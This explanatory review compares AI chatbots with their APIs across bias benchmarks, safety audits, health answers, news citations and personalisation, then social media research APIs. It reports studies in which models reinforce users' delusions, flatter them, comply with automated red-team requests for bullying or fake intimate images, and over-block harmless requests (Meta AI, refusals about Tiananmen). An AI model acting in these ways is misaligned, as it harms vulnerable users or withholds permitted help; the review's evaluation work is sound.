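The two studies used different BBQ questions, which probably explains why the first study's scores were about 10 points higher overall. Wang and colleagues drew 200 questions at random, and about half of them combined race with gender or economic status. Encarnación and colleagues took 18 from each of 11 categories. The studies also accessed ChatGPT differently. The first used Enterprise accounts, which employers buy for their staff, with memory and other personal features turned off. The second used ChatGPT without logging in. So neither study measured what a typical logged-in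 consumer gets, and the difference in either accounts or questions could have reversed the result.

A product's score can also change between two tests in the same study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.1% on BBQ in the main product runs of Wang and colleagues. When the team repeated the questions to compare three accounts, all three scored about 84%. That 9-point difference is six times the gap the study reports between the API and the product for Sonnet on BBQ. The repeat scores are almost identical to Claude Haiku's, so the software may have selected the wrong model, but the product may also have changed.

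The style of the questions also limits both studies. Few people type multiple-choice exam questions into a chatbot, and the prompts for one science benchmark included 25 worked examples before the real question. A product designed for conversation may do worse than an API on such prompts but at least as well on ordinary requests.

Much larger gaps can appear on a single question. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where 13 of 15 runs returned zero. Three months earlier, the two scores had been close, at 75 and 72. Gemini 3 Pro scored the argument higher on the web, at 36 compared with 15 through the API, while GPT-5.2 gave it about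 20 through both. The researchers set the API's temperature to zero but could not do the same on the web, which may explain some of the extra variation there but is unlikely to explain Grok's gap between 75 and 5.5.

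## Do refusals and safety behaviour differ between the API and the product?

Refusals and safety behaviour differ between the API and the product, but neither is safer in general. In one set of long conversations, GPT-4o behaved much less harmfully in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5 scored slightly worse in ChatGPT. Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about these differences because they seldom provoke refusals. Encarnación and colleagues, for instance, saw only six refusals in 4,812 responses. Other researchers have instead used disturbing conversations, sensitive questions and persistent requests for harmful material.

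### Conversations about delusions and conspiracies

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to someone who may be losing touch with reality. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route (API or product). Five of the 14 opening messages suggested mania or psychosis, five raised conspiracy theories, and four were more open-ended. In one message, the user had slept for two hours, believed that elevators were stopping at whichever floor came to mind, and wanted a plan for the day to suit "this state".

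Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting person who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but would not initiate it. Software passed the messages in the API conversations, while for the product, research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and a paid ChatGPT account, using a temporary chat each time.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four protective behaviours. In one harmful example, during a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal denial. The graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average total strength per reply, so a score of 6 could mean two strong instances or six mild ones.

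| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalating the drama | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All protective behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
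| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's harmful score was 5.3 points higher through the API than in ChatGPT, or 1.7 times as high. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's harmful score was 0.3 points higher in ChatGPT, with a margin of about 1.5, so there may be no real difference. GPT-5 also showed less protective behaviour in ChatGPT, but that difference is just short of statistically significant. These margins assume the conversations are independent samples. Comparing pairs that began with the same message might narrow them.

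GPT-5 also looked like a bigger improvement over GPT-4o through the API than in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's harmful score was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API, but only 3.3 times in ChatGPT. A regulator who tested only the API would have ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the improvement for ChatGPT's users.

At the start of conversations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated the drama much more through the API than in ChatGPT, but after about turn 15 the two had similar scores. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT recommended professional help during the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly at around turn 7. A short test would therefore have made ChatGPT look much safer than the API, even though a person who kept talking for hours might have noticed little benefit.

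GPT-4o may have scored better in ChatGPT partly because some of its replies were routed to another model. OpenAI had begun testing its router for sensitive conversations in late September 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that it also operates through the API. Routing would fit the results by topic, since protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour in three of the five mania and psychosis conversations but in none of the five about conspiracies. It fits the fading less well, because a router should switch models more often as a conversation becomes more disturbing. According to the statement reproduced by Willison, ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks, but asking adds a message to the conversation being tested.

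The two routes received the same prompts only at the start. Kimi K2 then responded to whatever the chatbot had just written, so a small early difference could grow over the next 19 turns. This resembles real conversation, but the scores measure how whole conversations developed, not how each route answers the same message. With only 14 conversations per condition, a few that went badly could change an average considerably.

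The graders agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 between their scores for total harmful and protective behaviour. The correlation was 0.68 for suggestions of outside help but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the harmful advice row of the table is the least reliable. The research assistants who copied messages into ChatGPT also knew which route they were grading. This is less of a concern because GPT-5 graded every conversation as well and produced the same overall pattern. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through a broker, OpenRouter, and had to assume that the models behind it matched those in ChatGPT.

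### One API name, two opposite results

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with those of SpiralBench, an automated benchmark from which they had taken their opening messages. In SpiralBench's test in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, the model's harmful score was about ten times its protective score. In early October, under the same API name, the protective score was much higher than the harmful one. An automated grader produced both sets of scores. GPT-4o's scores barely changed between the two dates, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain GPT-5's shift.

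The most likely cause is an update to ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company made this update on 3 October to improve the model's responses to people in distress. The API name that Kirgis and colleagues used is meant to track ChatGPT's current snapshot, so its behaviour should have changed too. The share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93% on the company's test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on its test of unhealthy emotional reliance.

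OpenAI built these two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. After the update, the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the model gave slightly more false answers to factual questions.

The date of a test can therefore matter more than the route. If any of the ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5 took place before 3 October and the matching API conversations after it, the update could have made results differ between the routes.

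A dated safety test can show whether a fix worked, as the October results from Kirgis and colleagues probably do. They therefore go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" when a model can change so quickly under the same name. But OpenAI published its figures only on 27 October, and an auditor could not have told from the API name that the model behind it was new.

### Are chatbots more restrictive than APIs?

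For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 sensitive statements to test how Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 respond. The statements were divided equally among religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as violence and drugs. They ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to one about how to kill a national leader. During one week in October 2025, the team submitted each statement once through the API and once on the website.

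Two people and two AI models then judged which reply in each pair was more "moderated", or restricted. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge considered one route more restrictive. The judge saw no difference in the rest.

| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

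The difference is in the same direction in all three rows, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. In their headline figures, which are based on GPT-4o's ratings, the website was more restrictive in 18% of cases for both companies, while the API was more restrictive in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. These figures are weak evidence, because if the website and API were equally restrictive, a split at least as uneven as Gemini's 18 to 9 would still occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ChatGPT's 18 to 13 about 47% of the time.

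The human raters saw hardly any difference between the API and the product. They judged the two equally restrictive for 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs. Claude's ratings are much too lopsided to be due to chance, but they may reflect an unusual standard for what counts as a restriction, since Claude agreed with the human raters on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judges; it is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the moderation comparisons, kappa between the human and AI judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. About half of the sharpest disagreements concerned replies that gave the information with a warning, which one judge might treat as a restriction and another as sensible context. The human verdicts also have limits, because both human judges were study authors and judged the replies together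 instead of independently.

A separate program classified each reply on its own instead of comparing pairs. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website replies as moderated but only 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, it labelled fewer replies as moderated on the website (78%) than through the API (89%). The study's combined figures for the two companies, 82% for websites and 58% for APIs, hide the fact that the difference ran in opposite directions.

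Lipphardt and colleagues also supplied the instruction "You are an expert at responding to statements" as a system prompt through the API, but at the start of the user's message on the websites. A model may give a system prompt more weight than the same words from a user, so this difference alone could have changed some replies. They collected only one reply per statement from each route, so they could not measure how much replies to the same statement varied within a route.

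A more restrictive reply is not necessarily safer. The study counts as moderation both a refusal to explain how to kill somebody, which may prevent harm, and a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, which only withholds history. The team worries mainly about the second kind, arguing that people with the money and skills to use an API get fuller information than the public and that neither company discloses this. A large gap would make this a serious concern, but human raters found the websites more restrictive in a net two pairs out of 100 for each company. APIs can have strict filters too. When the team tried to use Gemini as another judge through its API, the service blocked every request to judge moderation, citing safety.

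### Psychological questionnaires and DeepSeek

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* compared seven models and found less hostile answers through the API, but its design makes the cause hard to identify. Fifteen Russian-speaking volunteers gave 11 questionnaires to the chatbots they normally used, starting a new chat for each. The volunteers had used these products, which had memory functions, for more than six months, while the API models had no such history.

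The study found a correlation of 0.63 between the volunteers' answers and those of their chatbots, and suggests that the models partly adapt to their users. But most people and most models tend to score higher on the same scales, so a chatbot's answers would probably correlate with a stranger's as well. A better test would compare each chatbot with its own user and with the other 14 volunteers.

The prompts also differed. Through the API, the researchers asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the volunteers asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's "state". The study describes the models as the same on both routes, but two of those used in the products, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, are missing from its list of API models. The results show that different set-ups can produce different questionnaire answers, but they are poor evidence that products are more hostile to users.

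Two of the seven were models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The volunteers used DeepSeek's own chatbot, while the researchers reached the models through Together AI, another company that hosts them. This is a promising way to study DeepSeek because the company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outsiders can therefore run the models without any filters the company adds to its app. But questionnaires about anxiety, aggression and relationships cannot show whether the app refuses questions that the model would answer.

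The DeepSeek results also show how easily an auditor could miscount refusals. DeepSeek-R1 failed to give a usable answer 53 times through Together AI, far more often than any other model, but usually because it attempted the questionnaire and got the format wrong. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed 17 times, because it refused on safety grounds or asked for more information. Counting every failure as a refusal would make R1 look more cautious than gpt-oss-20b.

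### When a company says its chatbot has more safeguards

Companies sometimes dismiss API tests as unrepresentative of their chatbots, as Meta did with Proof News' election test. A similar argument followed two 2025 studies of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful content online.

The first study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, appeared in August. It reports that researchers posing as three teenagers received dangerous advice from the ChatGPT product within minutes. To test ChatGPT on a larger scale, they then sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs through the API, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The 53% figure therefore describes only the API, not the product.

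In October, CCDH reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than the model it replaced. According to Futurism, 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's 120. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements made earlier that month, including the updated model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. It also said that CCDH had tested the API, not the chatbot, and that the chatbot had more safeguards.

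If OpenAI was right about the method, some descriptions of the study were misleading. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised the results as applying to GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". The difference between the API and ChatGPT mattered because CCDH was asking European regulators to intervene.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved less harmfully in ChatGPT than through the API, though on different topics. The October update also helped with requests for self-harm instructions, one of the subjects CCDH had tested. In OpenAI's own tests on these requests, the share of replies within its policies rose from 80.5% to 89%. OpenAI (2025) also stated that it automatically moved ChatGPT users it identified as under 18 to a more protected version, a protection that an API test would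 miss.

Some evidence also supports CCDH. In its August study, ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to what Steel and colleagues describe as simulated accounts of 13-year-olds, despite the product's safeguards. In OpenAI's later tests, nearly a fifth of the replies that ChatGPT's August model gave to the self-harm requests broke the company's own policies. For GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT was safer than the API. OpenAI was also still building its age-prediction system to protect teenagers and, according to Steel and colleagues, began introducing it only in January 2026.

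CCDH's ranking of the two models is less certain. If the two sets of 120 responses were independent samples and the models were equally harmful, a gap as large as 63 to 52 would still appear about 15% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 much less harmful than GPT-4o through both the API and the product, but they tested a later version of GPT-5 and asked about different things.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable, but critics have few ways to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test ChatGPT's router at scale because no API includes it. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by offering an API that includes the router, or by running CCDH's prompts through ChatGPT and publishing the replies.

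### Persistent requests for harmful material

The audit by Steel and colleagues is the broadest comparison of safety behaviour across the two routes. In May and June 2026, an automated user spent up to 20 turns trying to get each chatbot to produce harmful material. The audit covered ten objectives in English and French, including messages to bully a child and content that promotes hatred. It made up to three attempts at each and gathered 60 valid conversations per route. The table shows how many ended with the chatbot fully complying.

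| System | API | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

Only ChatGPT shows a large gap between the API and the app, and its app mostly used a smaller model than the API. The audit counted a reply as full compliance only if it was both convincing and specific, so the smaller model may have scored as safer because it was less capable and gave vaguer answers, not because it was more cautious.

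The differences for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. Claude is the cleanest comparison because the API and the product both used Haiku 4.5. Across the whole audit, Claude failed four times in the product, all involving help with making fake intimate images, and once through the API.

Meta AI had no public API, so Steel and colleagues could test only the product. It complied in just 5% of conversations because it blocked 87% of them, generally in response to harmless opening messages. A product can therefore score well on a test of harmful replies without being able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

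In 27% of the tests, the same chatbot fully complied on one attempt but not on another, even though the objective, language and route were the same. Some of this variation came from the automated user, which worded its messages differently each time.

Changing the model version could also matter more than changing the route. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests. Overall compliance rose only from 58% to 62%, but the rates for some types of request changed a lot, in both directions. The new model complied with 4 of 12 requests related to self-harm, down from 10, and with all 6 related to bullying, up from 1.

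Steel and colleagues describe the API's safety as a "floor" for products that other companies build on it. This fits an app whose developer adds nothing to the model. But what a company adds to its own chatbot could make the answers more or less harmful, so an auditor cannot treat an API result as the worst case for the product.

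## Do health answers, news sources and personal accounts show the same gap?

The gap differs between health answers, news sources and personal accounts. ChatGPT gives patients much the same medical content as the API but presents it differently, and it often cites different websites. Real users' accounts produce more varied recommendations than the API does, but it is unclear how much of that variety comes from the information the chatbot has about each person.

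### Fifty questions from patients

Pu and colleagues asked the API and ChatGPT 50 health questions from patients on an online medical platform. They asked each question three times through each route, using GPT-5.3, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and GPT-5.4, a paid option that they ran with web search. In August 2026 they repeated the test in ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for personal health questions, using GPT-5.3.

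In the table below, "invitation to continue" means a request for more details or an offer to produce something else, such as a checklist.

| Average result | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
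| Answers asking for more details | 54.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Answers with any invitation to continue | 70.7% | 98.0% | 100% | 98.7% | 67.3% |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer than the API's, easier to read and more likely to invite a reply. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were still slightly longer than the API's, but they were harder to read and much less likely to invite a reply. An auditor can't measure the gap once and use it to correct later API results, because adding GPT-5.3's gap to GPT-5.4's API results would have made them less accurate.

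The requests for details may matter most to patients. Someone who mentions chest pain might not think to say that it spreads to one arm until the chatbot asks. But Pu and colleagues ended every conversation after the first answer, so they could not tell whether the extra questions led to better advice or only prolonged the conversation.

Readability differed more between models than between the API and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were at an eighth-grade reading level with GPT-5.3 and nearly a twelfth-grade level with GPT-5.4, while the API and ChatGPT differed by about one grade with either model.

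### Did the medical advice change?

The medical content differed much less than the presentation. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and specialist referrals that each answer raised beyond those in the patient's question. They measured overlap as the number of items two answers shared divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

With GPT-5.3, an API answer and a ChatGPT answer overlapped by 61.5% on average, compared with 65.3% for two answers from the same route. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 58.6% and 61.9%. More than a third of the items therefore appeared in only one of the two answers even when a patient asked again through the same route, and switching routes raised that share by only three to four percentage points.

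The levels of care that the answers named did not differ significantly between routes. Pu and colleagues used five levels: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department and calling 911. For GPT-5.3, the overlap was 66.4% between routes and 69.6% within them. For GPT-5.4, it was 71.4% and 74.0%.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the measure is crude. GPT-5.4's answers named about four of the five levels on average, and any two answers that each name four must share at least three, an overlap of at least 60%. Answers can also name the same levels but give different advice. One might tell a patient to call 911 now and rest until help arrives, while another might suggest resting and calling 911 only if the pain gets worse. With 50 questions, the study could also have missed a rare but dangerous difference.

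An API study is therefore a fair guide to which medical topics ChatGPT will raise with a patient, but a poor guide to how readable its answer will be or whether it will ask the patient any questions. Results from either the API or the user interface don't tell us much about whether the patient would judge the urgency correctly.

Pu and colleagues report nearly 70 p-values without adjusting for multiple tests. Only three results lose significance under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, two about offers of further material and one about disclaimers. The large differences in presentation remain significant, as does the small difference in medical content.

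ChatGPT Health raised almost the same medical points as ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child may not get the specialised version. The researchers also didn't connect any medical records or fitness data, which are probably what is most likely to change the advice.

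### Which websites do the answers cite?

The API and ChatGPT differed more clearly in their sources. With GPT-5.4, an API answer and a ChatGPT answer to the same health question shared 10.9% of the web pages they cited, compared with about 17.5% for two answers from the same route. Each answer cited four or five pages, so even two answers from the same route typically had only one or two in common. Encarnación and colleagues had also found little overlap in ChatGPT's sources, but did not compare it with the overlap between answers from the same route.

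The gap was larger for shopping advice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini each question three times without logging in, and sent it to the matching API a fraction of a second after the chatbot answered. The table compares their results with the health study's. The same-route figures are averages for the API and the chatbot.

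| Questions and chatbot | Websites shared between routes | Websites shared within a route | Pages shared between routes | Pages shared within a route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, ChatGPT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Shopping, ChatGPT | 12.0% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| Shopping, Gemini | 14.8% | 36.4% | 11.9% | 31.3% |

In 60.9% of the ChatGPT shopping pairs, the API and the chatbot had no website in common. Timing is unlikely to explain this. The researchers repeated questions on the same chatbot about two hours apart, so changes in search results should have reduced the overlap between those repeats more than the overlap between the API and the chatbot.

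A difference in models could explain part of the gap for ChatGPT, whose website does not show logged-out users which model they are using. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it named the model they were using through the API, but chatbots are not reliable on that question. Gemini displayed its model, and the researchers used the same one through the API, yet its gap was just as large.

The APIs and the chatbots also cited different kinds of source. ChatGPT's website cited more technology publications, such as TechRadar and Tom's Hardware, while its API cited more manufacturers, including Nvidia and Asus. A consumer regulator who tested only the API might conclude that ChatGPT relies heavily on manufacturers' claims, when its users mostly see links to reviews and other editorial sites. For Gemini, YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear through the API than in the chatbot,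 and Reddit was 29 points more likely.

These results cover the links shown next to an answer, which may not be the pages that shaped it. OpenAI's API returned an average of 37 pages from each search, and the answer cited about three. The study also compared only the sources from the two routes, not the products they recommended, so it can't show whether a shopper would get different advice.

### News outlets and licensing deals

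For news, a chatbot's choice of sources may also depend on which publishers its owner has paid. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the outlets that ChatGPT cited on its website with those it cited through the API, and examined whether publishers with licensing deals had an advantage. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study analysed more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Some prompts simply requested news, and others asked for a broad mix of sources.

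Two news sites owned by the publisher Axel Springer, welt.de and bild.de, received about 13% of the citations on ChatGPT's website but only 2% through the API. Welt.de was the most cited source on the website and ranked 61st through the API. Axel Springer has a licensing deal with OpenAI that gives ChatGPT access to articles from both outlets for news summaries, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023).

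The deal with Axel Springer may explain some of this gap, but it cannot explain why public broadcasters also made up a larger share of sources on the website (34.6%) than through the API (12.2%). ChatGPT's website may favour well-known outlets, while the API leans towards Wikipedia (almost 15% of its citations) and obscure local sites. Licensing remains a plausible cause, though, because Axel Springer's share was six or seven times as high on the website as through the API, while the broadcasters' share was about three times as high. Tracking the same outlets before and after a deal took effect would be a better test.

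Legal restrictions can also keep an outlet out of a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5. The BBC tells automated programs not to copy its pages and has threatened to sue AI firms that copy them without permission. The study suggests that companies that comply tend to cite the BBC less. If an outlet is missing from either the API's answers or the answers users see, an auditor should therefore check whether the company had permission to use the outlet there.

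The range of sources in the German study changed from week to week, which is another reason to test the API and the website at the same time. Asking for a broad mix of sources increased the number of sites cited by a factor of 1.9 on the website, compared with 1.4 through the API. The added sites included news-pravda.com, which reportedly has ties to the Russian government, and some web addresses that did not exist.

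### Eight hundred personal accounts

Most people who use a chatbot regularly have an account with some history, but none of the tests above used such accounts. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States each paste 13 prompts into the chatbot from their own accounts and copy the answers into a survey. The participants were divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

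Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the person might like. Two were multiple-choice questions from a college medicine test, and two asked whether an action was ethically acceptable. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

The personal accounts gave more varied recommendations than the API on all nine topics. When the prompt asked for five companies, the API included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, while the personal accounts included them 35% and 37% of the time. On one of the medical questions, the personal accounts collectively gave all four possible answers, which the API did not. This is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because the researchers chose test questions whose answers already varied through the API.

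According to the study's preprint, 1,606 people started the survey and only 800 finished. Some who quit didn't want to log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. The researchers also checked 50 links to participants' conversations. Of the 32 links that were usable, four led to conversations that contained earlier messages, even though participants were told to start a new chat each time.

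### Does the variety come from the user or the product?

Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the extra variety to personalisation, but they did not ask the same questions in chatbot accounts with no history. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of each user's history from the effect of everything else that ChatGPT and Gemini add to a model. For example, a hidden instruction to offer less obvious suggestions could have made Tesla rarer in everyone's answers.

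*Personalization Double Binds*, a companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that dating apps for particular groups appeared in some users' ChatGPT answers but never through the API, and treats this as a sign of at least minimal personalisation. But ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, of whom only two identified as queer men. If ChatGPT was personalising those answers, it was very inaccurate, and a general difference between ChatGPT and the API would explain them at least as well.

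Other answers hardly varied. When 387 people asked ChatGPT what to cook for dinner, it suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of them. The paper found little personalisation by race or gender overall, though men and women got clearly different haircut suggestions.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a user's history by adding that history to API requests. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a research chatbot for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a memory profile of each student. They measured how often the advice was too agreeable, meaning it found no fault with the person asking.

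The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the researchers gave it artificial conversations, so some of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation at all. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and also found that user profiles and stored memories made flattery worse.

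These experiments show that a user's history can change a model's behaviour, but not how much it does so in ChatGPT or Gemini, which may select and use memories differently.

### What a clean test account misses

A clean account, with no memories, custom instructions or earlier chats, makes a comparison with the API easier to interpret. But it shows what a new user would see, and an account can change a lot even if its owner never deliberately changes it.

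*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined data donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of their stored memories without being asked to. In the survey by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of active ChatGPT users were unaware of the memory feature.

Suppose a chatbot endorses a bad plan 20% of the time in a clean account. Half of its real users get the same rate, but the other half have saved memories that make it more agreeable, which raises their rate to 40%. The average for real users is then 30%, so a test using only the clean account would understate the rate by 10 points and wouldn't show which users are most at risk.

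The same problem could affect medical advice. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A test in a clean account could neither confirm nor rule out such a failure.

Simulations of users may be unrealistic. Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the API models either other people's past chats or invented personal profiles. Recommendations varied less than in real accounts when the models had the chats, and tended to vary more when they had the profiles.

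The researchers also tested 514 academic questions with ten simulated users. When they gave GPT-4o mini past chats, at least one simulated user got an answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary API runs. This happened for 23% of the questions. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers, so the chats probably explain only part of that 23%.

A better test would have volunteers ask the same questions in their own accounts with memory on and with memory off, several times each and in random order. Comparing the two sets of answers would show what memory adds. If the volunteers also switched off their custom instructions, comparing the memory-off answers with the API's would show how much of the gap comes from the rest of the product.

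## Do social media research APIs show what users see?

Social media research APIs show only part of what users see. The largest reported gaps in API data come mainly from companies' published rules and from posts that disappeared before researchers looked for them. Other gaps come from technical faults or have no known explanation. The clearest evidence that a company tried to influence what regulators could find comes from Meta's Ad Library, but comparing the two sources would have shown no difference in that case.

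The auditor records the posts that a recommendation algorithm delivers to an account, then looks up each one through the research API. Each post has a fixed author and date, so the API should return that exact post, unlike in the chatbot comparison, where some variation between answers is normal. If the API doesn't return the post, the auditor has to find out whether the API left it out or it was already gone from the platform.

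### Two accounts and 4,000 posts

For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one sock-puppet account on Instagram and one on TikTok. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from 16 July to 6 November 2024, around the US presidential election. The TikTok account browsed the For You feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around the German federal election. Both feeds recommend public posts, including posts from creators the user doesn't follow.

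Each account posed as an adult man in Switzerland and followed political accounts. An AI model rated how relevant each post was to the election, and software liked the relevant ones, which made the platform more likely to recommend similar posts. In over 200 hours of browsing, the software saved more than 4,000 posts as the platforms delivered them, so later deletions could not affect this half of the comparison. About 41% of the Instagram posts and 10% of the TikTok posts were political.

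Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for these posts in TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library, Meta's equivalent. They report retrieving around 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

Matching was simple on TikTok, because every video has an ID that the API accepts. The Content Library replaces Instagram's IDs with its own, so the researchers could not look up posts by ID. They first uploaded the creators' account addresses to see which creators the library included, and counted every post by a missing creator as missing. For the other creators, they searched for each post's caption within a range of dates. They checked 114 posts by hand, because 79 had no caption and 35 had the same caption as another creator's post.

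### Why were half the Instagram posts missing?

Meta's library has always excluded accounts below a minimum number of followers, and Meta has lowered that minimum twice. The table shows how many of the Instagram posts each version of the rule would exclude.

| Minimum followers | When the rule applied | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
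| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

The reported loss of 50% is almost exactly what the oldest rule would exclude, but Meta had dropped that rule about four months before the researchers began their searches. The rule in force during the searches would have excluded only 11% of the posts, and other causes are unlikely to have brought the total back to 50%. The reported figure therefore probably comes from applying the old rule to the creators' follower counts. It is a fair estimate of what the library left out during the US election, but it greatly overstates what Meta's follower rule excludes now.

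The delay and the matching could have affected the figure only if it comes from the searches rather than from follower counts. The researchers searched for the Instagram posts roughly four to eleven months after collecting them, and they don't report how many were still on Instagram by then. A creator who had changed username would have seemed to be missing, along with all of their posts, and an edited caption could have hidden a single post. The 114 posts checked by hand are a smaller concern because they make up less than 3% of the posts from the two platforms.

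### Had the TikTok posts already gone?

On TikTok, the delay could explain nearly all of the loss. Bekavac and Mayer found that 23.3% of the videos were no longer on the platform by 4 March 2025. Creators or moderators had deleted some, and others had become unavailable, for example because an account had gone private. The API searches began that month and missed about 25% of the videos. TikTok's API also excludes creators under 18, who made 0.6% of the videos. These two causes leave about 1% of the videos missing without an explanation, and more videos probably disappeared before the last searches in June. The result is therefore compatible with an API that returned almost every eligible video still on TikTok.

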